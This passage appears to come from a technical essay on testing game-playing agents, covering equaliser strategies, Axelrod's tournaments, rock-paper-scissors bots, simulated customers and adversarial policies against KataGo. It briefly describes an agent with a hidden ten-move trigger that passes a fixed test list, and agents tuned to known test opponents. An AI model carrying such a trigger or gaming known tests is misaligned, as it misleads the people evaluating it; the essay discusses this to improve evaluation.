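*On the implementation of zero-determinant strategies in repeated games* (2023) defines these strategies for repeated games with any number of players and gives a condition for them to exist. Some games have no equaliser. Suppose two players each press one of two buttons in every round. The first button gives whoever presses it a reward of 1, and the second gives 0. Each player sees which button the other pressed. Neither player can affect the other's reward, so an agent that always presses the first button always scores higher than one that never does. The Left maximum of fine discrimination in this game is 1.

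#### What equalisers do to a test

An equaliser is a simple opponent that can hold an agent at a bad result whatever the agent does, so an able agent can't show its ability. The paper treats this as a weakness of the prisoner's dilemma as a test of social intelligence. But the problem arises only if the tester chooses such an opponent. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies* reports that zero-determinant strategies, which include equalisers, are not evolutionarily stable and evolve into less coercive ones, so a tester who takes opponents from a population that has evolved in the game may not find many equalisers.

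A finite test can also fail to reveal an equaliser. Over 100 rounds against the opponent with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4, chance gives an agent's average a standard deviation of about 0.06. Two copies of an agent that always blames would finish with different averages more than 90% of the time. A tester who applied the crude measure to these averages would report a fine discrimination above 0.9, although the true value is 0.

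Equalisers also show why a good value for one property can be of little use. The equaliser with p = 1/2 gives every agent -1/3, and the one with p = 1 gives every agent 1/3. Together they guarantee a reward dependency of 1, as the constant cooperator and blamer do. But every agent gets the same two rewards, so fine discrimination is 0 and the test can't distinguish between agents.

The values for the two small games are as follows.

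| Property | Game | Left range | Right range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action dependency | Matching pennies | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| Action dependency | Prisoner's dilemma | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| Reward dependency | Matching pennies | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| Reward dependency | Prisoner's dilemma | 0 | 1 |
| Fine discrimination | Matching pennies | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| Fine discrimination | Prisoner's dilemma | 0 | 0 to 1 |

### The trouble with clones

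Many of these zeros come from clones. If all the populating agents are clones, swapping one for another changes nothing, so the Left maxima of action dependency and reward dependency are 0. If two evaluated agents are clones, they earn the same in every line-up pattern, so the Right minimum of fine discrimination is 0. These arguments don't depend on the rules of the game, so the three zeros are the same in any environment, including chess, football and the game with two buttons.

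Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo partly recognised this, calling the zeros for the two dependencies unsurprising because the populating agents could all behave identically. Yet they conclude that a bad choice of populating agents would be disastrous for these properties, and they list action dependency among the properties that existing environments cover badly. That criticism of the environments is hard to sustain. The Left maximum of action dependency is 0 because of clones, and the Right minimum is 0 because an agent can ignore the others. A designer could change only the Right minimum, by letting agents restrict one another's actions, as the paper recommends.

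An obvious remedy is to exclude clones, but the exclusion has to apply to how agents behave in the particular environment. On a strict reading, the definitions already exclude identical agents, since an agent is a rule for choosing actions and two identical rules are one rule. However, the same agents are supposed to work in many environments, so two different rules could play football differently and still be clones in matching pennies.

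For action dependency, this changes the Left maximum in the prisoner's dilemma from 0 to 1, which is no more informative. If no two opponents in a finite set are clones, an evaluated agent can play at random for long enough to reveal the differences between them, and then use its own moves to repeat everything the opponent did. Its sequence of actions then has a different distribution against each opponent, so action dependency under the crude measure is 1 for every permitted set of opponents.

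A finer measure, which takes the size of differences into account, makes values near 0 possible again. For example, two opponents might always cooperate from round two on, but cooperate in round one with probabilities 0.5 and 0.501. They are not clones, but for any agent facing them, the probability of any event differs by at most 0.001 between the two. The measure will therefore be close to 0 for this pair, and the tester can bring it as close to 0 as desired by shrinking the gap between the two probabilities. Preventing this would require choosing a minimum distance between populating agents, and the Left maximum would then depend on that choice as well as on the environment.

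Reward dependency fares better, at least with the crude measure. In the prisoner's dilemma, its Left maximum stays at 0 without clones, because the opponent with the running total and the one with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4 behave differently but both hold every agent to 0. In matching pennies, a random player and a player that shows heads once and then plays at random also hold every agent to 0. In the game with two buttons, the Left maximum rises to 1, because an agent can tell any two different opponents apart and press the rewarded button more often against one of them.

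The value now distinguishes between environments, but a low value no longer means what the paper takes it to mean. Opponents can suppress reward dependency by cancelling whatever the agent does in the two games where they have power over its reward, but not in the game where they have none.

Excluding clones does not change the Right minimum of fine discrimination, because agents can randomise. Suppose three evaluated agents that behave differently earn 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 against a single opponent. A fourth agent chooses at random at the start to play like the lowest scorer, with probability 1/3, or like the highest, with probability 2/3. Its expected reward is 0.3, the same as the middle agent's, although the two are not clones. With more line-up patterns, the argument needs more agents. By Radon's theorem, any N + 2 points in N-dimensional space can be split into two groups whose convex hulls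 meet. Applying this to the rewards of N + 2 agents in N patterns gives two different mixtures of agents with the same expected reward in every pattern.

In the table, only the Right minimum of reward dependency and the Left maximum of fine discrimination depend on the rules. The Right minimum is 0 in matching pennies and 1 in the prisoner's dilemma. The Left maximum is 0 in both games, because both have equalisers, and 1 in the game with two buttons.

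### When two opponents are not enough

The paper uses a lemma to work with the smallest possible sets of agents. This lemma can fail for the populating agents, even in a two-slot game, if the tester has only a finite pool to choose from.

Consider a version of matching pennies in which each player shows 1, 2 or 3. The player in slot 1 gets 1 if the numbers match and -1 if they differ, and slot 2 gets the opposite. The tester owns three programs, each of which always shows the same number, and the agents to be evaluated are of the same three types. In slot 1 they earn:

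| Evaluated agent | Against always 1 | Against always 2 | Against always 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1 | -1 | -1 |
| Always 2 | -1 | 1 | -1 |
| Always 3 | -1 | -1 | 1 |

Each evaluated agent earns the same reward against two of the opponents and a different reward against the third. If the tester supplies only two opponents, say those that show 1 and 2, the agent that always shows 3 loses to both and has a reward dependency of 0. For any other two opponents, there is also an agent with a reward dependency of 0, so two opponents can't guarantee a higher value. If the tester supplies all three, every evaluated agent earns different rewards in exactly two of the three pairs of opponents, so its reward dependency is 2/3. In slot 2 the rewards change sign, but the result is the same.

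The Right minimum is therefore 2/3, while a calculation with two opponents gives 0. That calculation also gives the wrong Left maximum. For any two opponents, some evaluated agent reaches 1, but with all three none exceeds 2/3. The Left range is 0 to 2/3 and the Right range is 2/3 to 1, whereas the two-opponent calculation gives 0 to 1 for both and so wrongly implies that the choice of opponents makes no difference. No set of opponents produces either full range, since all three together always give exactly 2/3.

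The lemma fails here because of the order of choice. For any one evaluated agent, the average over three pairs of opponents can't be higher than the value for its best pair, so a tester who knew the agent could discard the third opponent. But the tester has to choose first, and each pair has a different agent that defeats it. Writing v(π, P) for the value of agent π on the pair P, with the average taken over the pairs,

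$$\min_{\pi}\;\underset{P}{\text{average}}\;v(\pi,P)\;\ge\;\underset{P}{\text{average}}\;\min_{\pi}\,v(\pi,P)$$

In this example the left side is 2/3 and the right side is 0.

The guarantee depends on which opponents and which evaluated agents are allowed. Suppose the tester adds an opponent that tosses a coin at the start and then always shows 2 or always shows 3. Together with the opponent that always shows 1, it guarantees a reward dependency of 1. The agent that always shows 1 earns 1 against the opponent that always shows 1 and -1 against the coin-tosser, while each of the remaining agents earns -1 against the first and averages 0 against the second. But if the evaluated agents may also randomise, one of them can show each number with probability 1/3. That agent averages -1/3 in slot 1 against every opponent, so the guarantee drops to 0 for every set of opponents.

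The paper's values for matching pennies and the prisoner's dilemma don't depend on the shortcut, because each value either equals the property's logical limit or comes from an evaluated agent that works against any set of opponents, however large.

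## What hand-built agents show and what they miss

Most of the agents in the examples so far are archetypes, simple hand-written agents that represent a type of behaviour, such as always cooperating or copying the opponent's last move. Testers also use archetypes as opponents in real tests. This often works well, but a minimum or maximum score based on a few archetypes may be misleading.

### The case for simple agents

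An archetype can settle a question. For example, the constant cooperator and the constant blamer guarantee the highest possible reward dependency in the prisoner's dilemma, so there is no need to try other opponents. Anyone can check this, because both agents' actions are obvious in every situation.

Hand-written programs also make it easier to repeat a test decades later. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs to two tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Both were won by tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. The code of the first tournament is lost, but in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the original Fortran code of the second tournament's 63 programs running again. When they replayed the tournament,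 tit for tat won again.

Reading the code also revealed a mistake in Champion, the program that had come second. It never set its count of the opponent's cooperative moves to zero, so the count could carry over from one match to the next. With the mistake corrected, Champion came twelfth. Nobody knows whether the mistake affected the original result. Finding an error like this inside a trained neural network would be much harder.

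A fixed program is also the same opponent for everyone, so if people and models play differently against it, its strategy can't be the reason. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) compares people with language models at repeated rock-paper-scissors, using 15 bots from an earlier experiment by Brockbank and Vul. Each model plays 20 games of 300 rounds against every bot, a total of 90,000 choices per model.

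Finally, a tester can learn a lot from a few opponents. Axelrod found that programs' scores against five of the entries accounted for about 98% of the variance in their average scores in the second tournament. In the rerun by Knight and colleagues, the same five accounted for about 96%, and adding more predictors improved this only a little. However, Axelrod chose the five from the tournament whose results they predict, and the scores against them are part of the average, so they might not predict the results of another tournament.

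### High anticipation without anticipating anything

Competitive anticipation is half the difference between an agent's average reward against a given opponent and its average reward against a random one. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo describe the highest value as perfect anticipation of what competitors will do. In the prisoner's dilemma, the general maximum is 2/3, but the agent that reaches it does something quite different from anticipating its competitors.

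Let c be the long-run share of rounds in which an agent cooperates with the random player. The random player doesn't respond to anything, so the agent earns -1/3 on average when it cooperates and 1/3 when it blames. Its overall average is therefore 1/3 - 2c/3. No agent can average more than 1 against any opponent, so

$$\text{competitive anticipation}\;\le\;\tfrac12\Big(1-\big(\tfrac13-\tfrac{2c}{3}\big)\Big)=\tfrac13+\tfrac{c}{3}$$

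Reaching 2/3 requires c = 1, which means the agent has to cooperate with the random player in practically every round, although it would earn more by blaming. An agent that plays optimally against the random player has c = 0 and can't score above 1/3.

The proof in the 2014 paper's appendix uses an agent that blames until the other player blames, and then cooperates forever. Against an opponent that always cooperates, it blames in every round and earns 1. The random player takes two rounds on average to blame for the first time, so the agent's expected average against it after n rounds is about -1/3 + 4/(3n), or -0.32 after 100 rounds, and -1/3 in the long run. So the value of 2/3 is correct, but this agent predicts nothing, and any opponent that blames once can exploit it forever.

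An agent can get half of the 2/3 without responding to its opponent. An agent that always blames gets 1/3 for competitive anticipation against an opponent that always cooperates, and -1/3 against one that always blames. It plays as well as possible against both, and against the random player, so the difference between the two scores comes entirely from whether the opponent cooperates or blames. The other half of the 2/3 comes from playing badly against the random player.

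In matching pennies, no agent can play badly against the random player, because every agent averages 0 against it. But an agent can still get a high value without anticipation, because the definition uses the best opponent for each slot separately. Suppose the tester supplies one opponent that always shows heads and one that always shows tails, and the evaluated agent always shows heads. The agent faces the first opponent in slot 1 and the second in slot 2, so it wins every round in both slots and gets 1/2, the general maximum.

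Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo call anticipation very elusive to formalise and present their definition as a simplified approach. Two changes would help. Subtracting the highest average that any agent can get against the random player, instead of the agent's own average, would remove the benefit of playing badly. It would also lower the maximum in the prisoner's dilemma to 1/3, but the agent that always blames would still reach it. Using the worst opponent instead of the best would lower the score of the agent that always shows heads in the matching pennies example to -1/2, while the agent that repeats its action after a win and switches after a loss would keep its 1/2.

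This second change only works if the tester prescribes a set of opponents that require different responses, because with a single opponent the best and the worst are the same. The result would then depend on that set as well as on the environment. A simpler precaution is to publish the witness next to every extreme so that readers can see what kind of behaviour produced it, although the number itself remains misleading.

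### Who else enters the tournament

The witness for 2/3 at least proves something about the game. But when testers use hand-built agents to compare other agents, the results also depend on which types someone thought to include.

Axelrod's first tournament had 14 invited entries and a random player. Every program played 200 rounds against each of the others and against a copy of itself. In each round, two cooperators got 3 points each and two defectors got 1 each. If only one player defected, that player got 5 and the other got 0. Axelrod ranked the programs by their total points. Tit for tat came first with an average of 504 points per game, and a program by Tideman and Chieruzzi was second with 500.

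Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, question what this result shows. The top eight programs were all "nice", meaning that they were never the first to defect. They cooperated with each other almost throughout and got about 600 points from each of these games, so their ranking depended on their games against the other programs. Two of those other programs, by Graaskamp and Downing, had the most influence on the ranking, and Axelrod called them "kingmakers".

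The published score table shows how strong this effect was. Without one or both kingmakers, four of the top programs have the following average scores over the remaining games.

| Program | All 15 | Without Downing | Without Graaskamp | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | **504** | 498 | 498 | 490 |
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 500 | 493 | **514** | 507 |
| Nydegger | 486 | **509** | 490 | **515** |
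| Stein and Rapoport | 478 | 498 | 489 | 511 |

If Downing's program is removed, Nydegger's wins, and if Graaskamp's is removed, Tideman and Chieruzzi's wins. With both removed, tit for tat drops to eighth out of thirteen, behind all the other nice programs. The two removed programs had finished only ninth and tenth.

A minimum can be even more sensitive than an average to which programs enter. Nydegger's program had the lowest minimum of the eight nice programs, 158, which it scored against Downing's. Its next-lowest score was 347, so if Downing had not entered, Nydegger's program would have had the highest minimum in the tournament.

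Rapoport and colleagues also tried a different format, going through all 756,756 ways of assigning the 15 programs to three groups of five, with the group winners playing a final. Tit for tat reached the final most often, in 42% of cases, but won only 11% of the tournaments. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30%, and Stein and Rapoport's 25%. These figures make tit for tat look worse than it was. The finalists were usually nice programs, and the total scores of the eight nice programs against each other differ by only about 5 points in nearly 4,800, so many of the finals must have been decided by a point or two.

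The ranking also depends on the criterion for success. If the winner is the program that beats the most opponents, tit for tat comes last, because it can never score more than the opponent it copies. Feld's program beat the most opponents but came eleventh on points.

#### More entrants and more tournaments

The second tournament was larger, but the entrants knew the results of the first, and many wrote programs that resembled tit for tat or cooperated well with it. On average, programs cooperated in 75% of rounds. Random choices also affected the outcome. In 25,000 reruns by Knight and colleagues, tit for tat won about 63% of the time and a program by Otto Borufsen won 31%.

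They then added strategies from a modern software library that had not been in the original tournament, averaging each pairing over many games to remove most of the luck. When they added one of the 209 new strategies at a time, tit for tat still won in 177 cases. In the other 32, about one in seven, the newcomer changed the winner but did not win itself. Another of the original programs won these, Borufsen's in 31 of them. With two, three and four newcomers, tit for tat won 72%, 61% and 75% of the tournaments. It is not clear why the last figure goes up again.

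Tit for tat did much worse when the changes were larger. When each action had a 1% chance of flipping by accident, Borufsen's program came tenth, ahead of tit for tat. In a tournament of all 272 strategies without this noise, the highest-placed original program was Borufsen's, at sixteenth. Eleven of the top sixteen were produced by training rather than written by hand.

Drawing many lists of opponents at random makes results depend less on any one list. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) drew about 11,400 lists of 3 to 195 entrants from a library of 195 strategies. For each list, they also drew a match length of up to 200 rounds and ran four tournaments: a standard one, one with noise, one with matches that could end after any round, and one with both. They gave each strategy a rank from 0 for first place to 1 for last, and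 compared the median ranks. For the tournaments with noise or random endings, they concentrated on those where the probability of a flipped action or of the match ending was at most 10% per round.

| Tournament | Best strategy | Median rank |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Evolved HMM 5 | 0.007 |
| With noise | DBS | 0 |
| With random endings | Evolved FSM 16 | 0 |
| With both | Raider | 0.022 |

Training produced Raider and the two strategies with "Evolved" in their names, while DBS was designed for noisy games. DBS's median of 0 means that it won at least half of the noisy tournaments it entered, not all of them, as the paper concludes. The last row is the least certain, because only 117 tournaments had both features at these levels.

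No strategy was best everywhere, but one trained with 5% noise was in the top four in all four types of tournament. Tit for tat was not in the top 15 in any of them. An earlier version of the study, *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020), gives tit for tat's median rank in standard tournaments as 0.34, so it typically finished about a third of the way down the list.

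Random draws account for the luck of drawing a particular list, but not for the choice of library. The library contains whatever people contributed, so a type of behaviour counts for more if more people wrote versions of it. In the 2020 version of the study, two entries called EasyGo and Fool Me Forever were found to be clones only after the data had been collected. Both blame until the other player blames and then cooperate forever, as the witness for competitive anticipation does.

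The rankings of these two entries also depend heavily on the settings. Both were among the top 15 for tournaments with random endings in the earlier version, which allowed any probability of ending between 0 and 1. Half of those tournaments therefore had matches that lasted two rounds or fewer on average, and starting by blaming is an advantage in such short matches. Neither entry is in the top 15 when the probability is at most 10%.

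Entrants can also exploit the way a tournament counts types. In a 2004 tournament that allowed several entries per team, a group from Southampton University submitted 60 programs that could recognise one another. Most of them sacrificed their own scores to help a few, and the group's programs took the top three places.

### Agents tuned to known opponents

Harper, Knight and colleagues trained ten of the top 15 strategies in the standard tournaments of Glynatsi and colleagues. In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), they trained the strategies to do well against more than 170 known opponents, most of which are in the library from which the tournaments drew their entrants. These tournaments can't show whether the strategies are good in general, because they mostly test them against opponents used in training.

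The benchmark in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) is a good setting for studying this problem. It uses 43 bots from two programming competitions in the early 2000s. They range from one that always plays rock and one that follows the digits of pi to the competition winners, Iocaine Powder and Greenberg. These two predict the opponent's next move in many ways and use whichever has worked best so far. A game lasts 1,000 rounds, with 1 point for a win and -1 for a loss.

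The benchmark gives each agent two scores: its average result against the 43 bots, and the best result any of those bots gets against it, which shows how exploitable the agent is. The overall score is the first minus the second.

| Agent | Average result | Most successful bot's result | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288 | 4 | 285 |
| PopRL (trained against the bots) | 258 | 11 | 247 |
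| Iocaine Powder | 255 | 5 | 250 |
| Language model (Chinchilla 70B) | 201 | 46 | 155 |
| Uniformly random player | 0 | 9 | -9 |
| Always rock | -610 | 1,000 | -1,610 |

The second score is a maximum over a fixed list of hand-built agents, so it is only a lower bound on how exploitable an agent is. To see how much it misses, Lanctot and colleagues trained eight learning agents against each bot for millions of games and took the best result. On average, the best trained agent beat a bot by 420 points, while the best of the 43 bots beat it by 316. The hand-built agents therefore exposed about three-quarters of the weakness that training exposed, with a small fraction of the computation. For most individual bots, the share was between half and all.

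These figures are for bots that nobody had tuned to the list. An agent can look much safer than it is if its designer knows the list. Suppose an agent plays like Greenberg unless its opponent opens with a particular sequence of ten moves, after which it always plays rock. If none of the 43 bots opens that way, the agent's scores are the same as Greenberg's. A player that moves at random would open that way only once in 59,049 games on average. But an opponent that knows the sequence will win nearly every round.

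Chance can push the second score in the opposite direction, because the most extreme of many noisy results tends to be too extreme. Nobody can exploit a uniformly random player, but the benchmark gives it 9 points rather than 0. The learning agents' scores come from averages over the 50 most recent evaluations. If each evaluation is one game, the average against a random player has a standard deviation of about 3.7 points, and the highest of 43 such averages will typically be around 8 by chance alone.

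#### Holding some bots back

The usual remedy for tuning is to keep some of the opponents secret. Lanctot and colleagues tried a version of this with a neural network that predicts a bot's next move. They trained it on games between 30 of the bots, tested it on games between the other 13, and repeated this with ten different splits. The network predicted moves correctly 69% of the time for the bots it had trained on and 56% for new ones. Random guessing would be right a third of the time, so the network kept more than half of its advantage over guessing when the bots were new. Accuracy depended mostly on whether the bot being predicted was new. It was still 67% when only that bot's opponent was new.

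Some of what a learner picks up from known bots therefore applies to new ones. But the new bots came from the same two competitions, and their programmers faced the same rules and often had similar ideas. The result doesn't show how well the network would do against a completely different kind of opponent. Secret bots also stop being secret once their designers publish them, or once developers have submitted enough agents to work out what improves their agents' scores.

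These 43 bots have been public for years, and researchers still use them. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) describes a method in which a language model writes programs to play a game, and it tests those programs against the same bots with the same scores. It notes that an agent can beat most of the bots, and so have a high average, but still be very exploitable by one of them. A language model's training data may also include the bots' code or discussions of Iocaine Powder, so the model could write a program tuned to the bots without anyone intending this.

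*Code-Space Response Oracles* uses a different kind of opponent for its second game, a small version of poker played repeatedly. This opponent plays a computed equilibrium strategy in every hand. This avoids having to think of opponent types, but it is possible only where the game is small enough to solve. The opponent also doesn't try to exploit anyone's mistakes, because it plays the same strategy whatever happens. Training new opponents against each agent is a more general remedy.

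### Language models as stand-ins for people

Some tests need participants that talk, such as an impatient customer, and a short program can't play that part. Testers now often give a language model a description of a person to play instead. The description serves as an archetype, but the participant's behaviour depends on how the model interprets it.

Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from simulated users, who ask an AI agent for help. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) reported that direct comparisons between simulated and real users in interactive settings were still scarce. Two larger comparisons followed in 2026. Both used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customers' requests, such as changes to an order, while a language model plays the customer.

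*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. The models were too cooperative, too similar in style, and rarely expressed frustration or wrote unclearly. This made the tasks easier, so agents succeeded more often than they did with real people. The simulated customers also rated the agents uniformly more positively than the real ones did.

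*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with real participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An agent's success rate changed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. Simulated customers made agents look better on moderately difficult tasks than real people did, but worse on hard ones. They matched real people least well when those people spoke African American Vernacular English or Indian English.

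In both studies, simulated customers distort the results, but not always in the same direction. Subtracting a few points from every success rate wouldn't correct this, because it would make the results for hard tasks even less accurate.

The similarity between the simulated customers is a particular problem for a tester who wants minimum and maximum scores. The language models write different sentences, but if nearly all of them are more patient and clearer than real customers, the lowest success rate among 31 simulations can still be higher than the rate with real people. Adding another model of the same kind won't help much.

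They also lack some advantages of archetypes. Nobody can read a language model's rule for choosing its next sentence, and the same description produces a different customer when the model changes. The 9-point difference that Seshadri and colleagues found was between populating agents that a tester might have listed under the same name. A test report therefore needs to give the exact model and prompt, and even then others can repeat the test only while the model is available.

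The obvious remedy is to check the simulated users against real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* introduces an index that measures how closely a model's behaviour and feedback resemble those of real users. But this check requires the human participants that the simulation was meant to replace. Its result also holds only for people like those participants, so a simulated customer that closely resembles American customers may not resemble Indian or Nigerian ones.

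Applying these figures directly to opponents and teammates would be risky, because customers and the agents that serve them mostly want the same thing, while opponents don't. If models are also too cooperative when a prompt tells them to be ruthless, a test will leave out the harshest opponents and its minimum scores will be too high. In a game with a few clearly defined actions, a tester can check for this by counting how often the model follows its description. But if the description is precise enough for that, a short program will follow it more reliably than the model.

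## Searching for extreme opponents and partners by learning

Suppose a player of rock-paper-scissors chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A win counts 1, a draw 0 and a loss -1. A tester has two archetypes, one that always plays rock and one that always plays scissors. The player averages 0 against the first and 1/4 against the second, so its lowest score is 0, the same as a perfect player's. But against an opponent that always plays paper, it loses half the rounds and wins a quarter, so it averages -1/4.

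The tester could have avoided this mistake by adding a third archetype, because the game has only three moves. Nobody can list every way of playing Go or football, so a tester can instead train a new agent to do as much damage as possible to the one under test.

### Best response and exploitability

The best response to a fixed set of other agents is the policy that scores highest against them. Against the rock-heavy player, the best response is to always play paper. If an opponent plays paper with probability p and scissors with probability s, the rock-heavy player averages (s - p)/4, which is lowest when p is 1.

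Exploitability measures how much a player loses by not playing perfectly when its opponent takes full advantage. In a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, there is an average reward v\* that perfect play guarantees. Writing u(π, σ) for the average reward of player π against opponent σ,

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi)=v^*-\min_{\sigma}u(\pi,\sigma)$$

In rock-paper-scissors, v\* is 0, so the rock-heavy player has an exploitability of 1/4. A player that chooses all three moves equally often has an exploitability of 0.

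If the two sides of a game have different roles, researchers usually measure how much each player could gain by switching to a best response while the other player's strategy stays the same, then average the gains over the roles. The average is 0 only in a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses this average and finds the best responses exactly by linear programming.

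Exact calculation is feasible for more games than it used to be. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, released exact exploitability calculations for five large games and used them to compare learning methods over 7,000 training runs. But Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, put two-player limit Texas hold'em, with about 10¹⁴ decision points, at the edge of what is feasible, and the no-limit version has about 10¹⁶⁰.

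### Training an opponent

For games beyond this limit, Timbers and colleagues replaced the exact best response with a trained one. A frozen agent is part of the environment for whoever plays against it, so ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning can train the response. The same method can be used to search for a minimum score.

1. Freeze the evaluated agent so that it no longer learns.
2. Put a new agent in the other slot and train it with rewards for lowering the frozen agent's score.
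3. Repeat the training from several different starting points.
4. Play the most damaging opponents again in fresh games, because the lowest of several noisy averages tends to be too low.
5. Report the lowest score together with the amount of training that went into finding it.

To search for a maximum, one rewards the new agent for raising the score instead. The same steps work for any other number that depends on the frozen agent and its opponents, such as the frozen agent's reward dependency, but the new agents then have to train as a set.

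This is easy against the rock-heavy player. A learner that tries each move a few hundred times will measure average scores of about 1/4 per round for paper, about 0 for rock and about -1/4 for scissors, and will settle on paper.

The result is a one-sided bound, since a worse opponent may exist. The amount of training is worth reporting because exploitability alone can be misleading. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with a single losing line is just as exploitable as a program that always resigns, although the strong program is much harder to exploit.

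They checked their method on players whose exact exploitability they could calculate. Each figure below is the total a best response gains across both seats, in the game's own units. Leduc poker is a small poker game played with a six-card deck, and the version of hold'em allows only four kinds of bet.

| Game | Frozen player | Exact value | Trained opponent | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's dice | Random | 1.56 | 1.47 | 94% |
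| Leduc poker | Random | 4.74 | 4.07 | 86% |
| No-limit hold'em | Random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 99% |
| No-limit hold'em | Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 100% |
| No-limit hold'em | Always calls | 2.33 | 1.61 | 69% |

The player in the last row follows a very simple rule, always calling, yet the trained opponent missed almost a third of its weakness. Local best response, an older method with hand-made poker knowledge, found 2.31 out of 2.33 because it assumes that the player it faces always calls, which is true here. Against the random player, local best response found only 5.69 out of 8.80. A tester can run both methods and keep the more extreme result, since each gives a valid bound.

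Training makes little sense when an exact calculation is possible. Timbers and colleagues needed 150 seconds to train an opponent for Leduc poker and 30 microseconds to calculate the exact best response.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

The best-known success of this kind of search is against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. It chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and the amount of search is measured in "visits" per move.

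In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries against a frozen copy of KataGo. An adversary could run KataGo's network on any position to predict its moves, but had no access to the network's weights. It learned only from its own moves, not KataGo's, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. An adversary with a random network would have lost every game and learned little, so Wang and colleagues started it against an early, weak version of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, they moved it to a later version or let KataGo search more.

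Their first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Training the adversary took 20.4 days of computing on one graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. Timbers and colleagues had found a similar trick against their own Go program, and noted that human players would have removed the dead stones and given their program the win. But KataGo had trained under the computer rules, so in that environment these were real losses.

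Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The first adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They repeated the search, and the new adversary found something more interesting. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically gives itself a better than 99% chance of winning for most of the game, and often notices the danger only one move before the capture. The trick also works without the ban on passing:

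| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, yet its average reward against this adversary is about -0.95 on the scale from -1 to 1. The adversary loses to amateurs. Its training took 2,223 processor days, about 14% of KataGo's.

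Hand-built opponents would probably have missed this. Wang and colleagues tried several simple attacks, and none worked well against the version with the ban on passing. Go players had also used KataGo for years without discovering the trick. But people could learn it once the search had found it. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without help from a computer.

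An extreme opponent for one agent may not be extreme for another. Without further training, the same adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Both programs share the weakness, since people have beaten them with the ring trick, but the adversary's version of the trick is tailored to KataGo.

#### New defences and new adversaries

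In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with such rings to start a small share of its training games. By May 2023, the old adversary won none of 50 games against a KataGo that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues trained the adversary for another 1,155 processor days. It then won 47% of games against the same network with 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training a new adversary against the improved KataGo. In the other, they built a new Go program with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the type of neural network KataGo uses. They then trained new adversaries against each program.

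| Defended program | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All the adversaries in the table use some form of the ring trick. The defences made the attacks harder. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, the win rate of the adversary in the first row fell from 65% to 27% when the same KataGo had 65,536 visits. But the defended programs were much better against the adversaries they had trained with than against new ones. After each round, KataGo quickly learned to beat the latest adversary more than 95% of the time at 256 visits.

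Developers can train against a known set of extreme opponents, as they can with the published rock-paper-scissors bots, so the tester has to repeat the search for each new version of an agent. Each search takes a lot of computing, though usually less than building the agent. The adversary with 81% in the table used less than 5% of the computing used for the agent it was trained to beat.

### When a search finds nothing

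A failed search may mean that the agent has no serious weakness, or just that the search was poor. The nine rounds of training by Tseng and colleagues include some poor searches. The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did relatively badly against the versions of KataGo they had trained to beat, so those versions looked robust. The ninth adversary then beat all of those versions. The earlier searches had apparently become stuck on strategies that no small change could improve.

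Something similar happened with the final version. One new adversary stopped improving after 1,401 processor days and won only 4% of games when KataGo had 4,096 visits. Judged by this adversary alone, KataGo's minimum score would be 0.92. But the ninth adversary won 42% of games even when KataGo had sixteen times as many visits, so the minimum with that many visits is 0.16 or less. The adversary that won 4% had started from an early version of Wang and colleagues' adversary, and the ninth from eight earlier rounds of attack, which shows why the choice of starting points matters.

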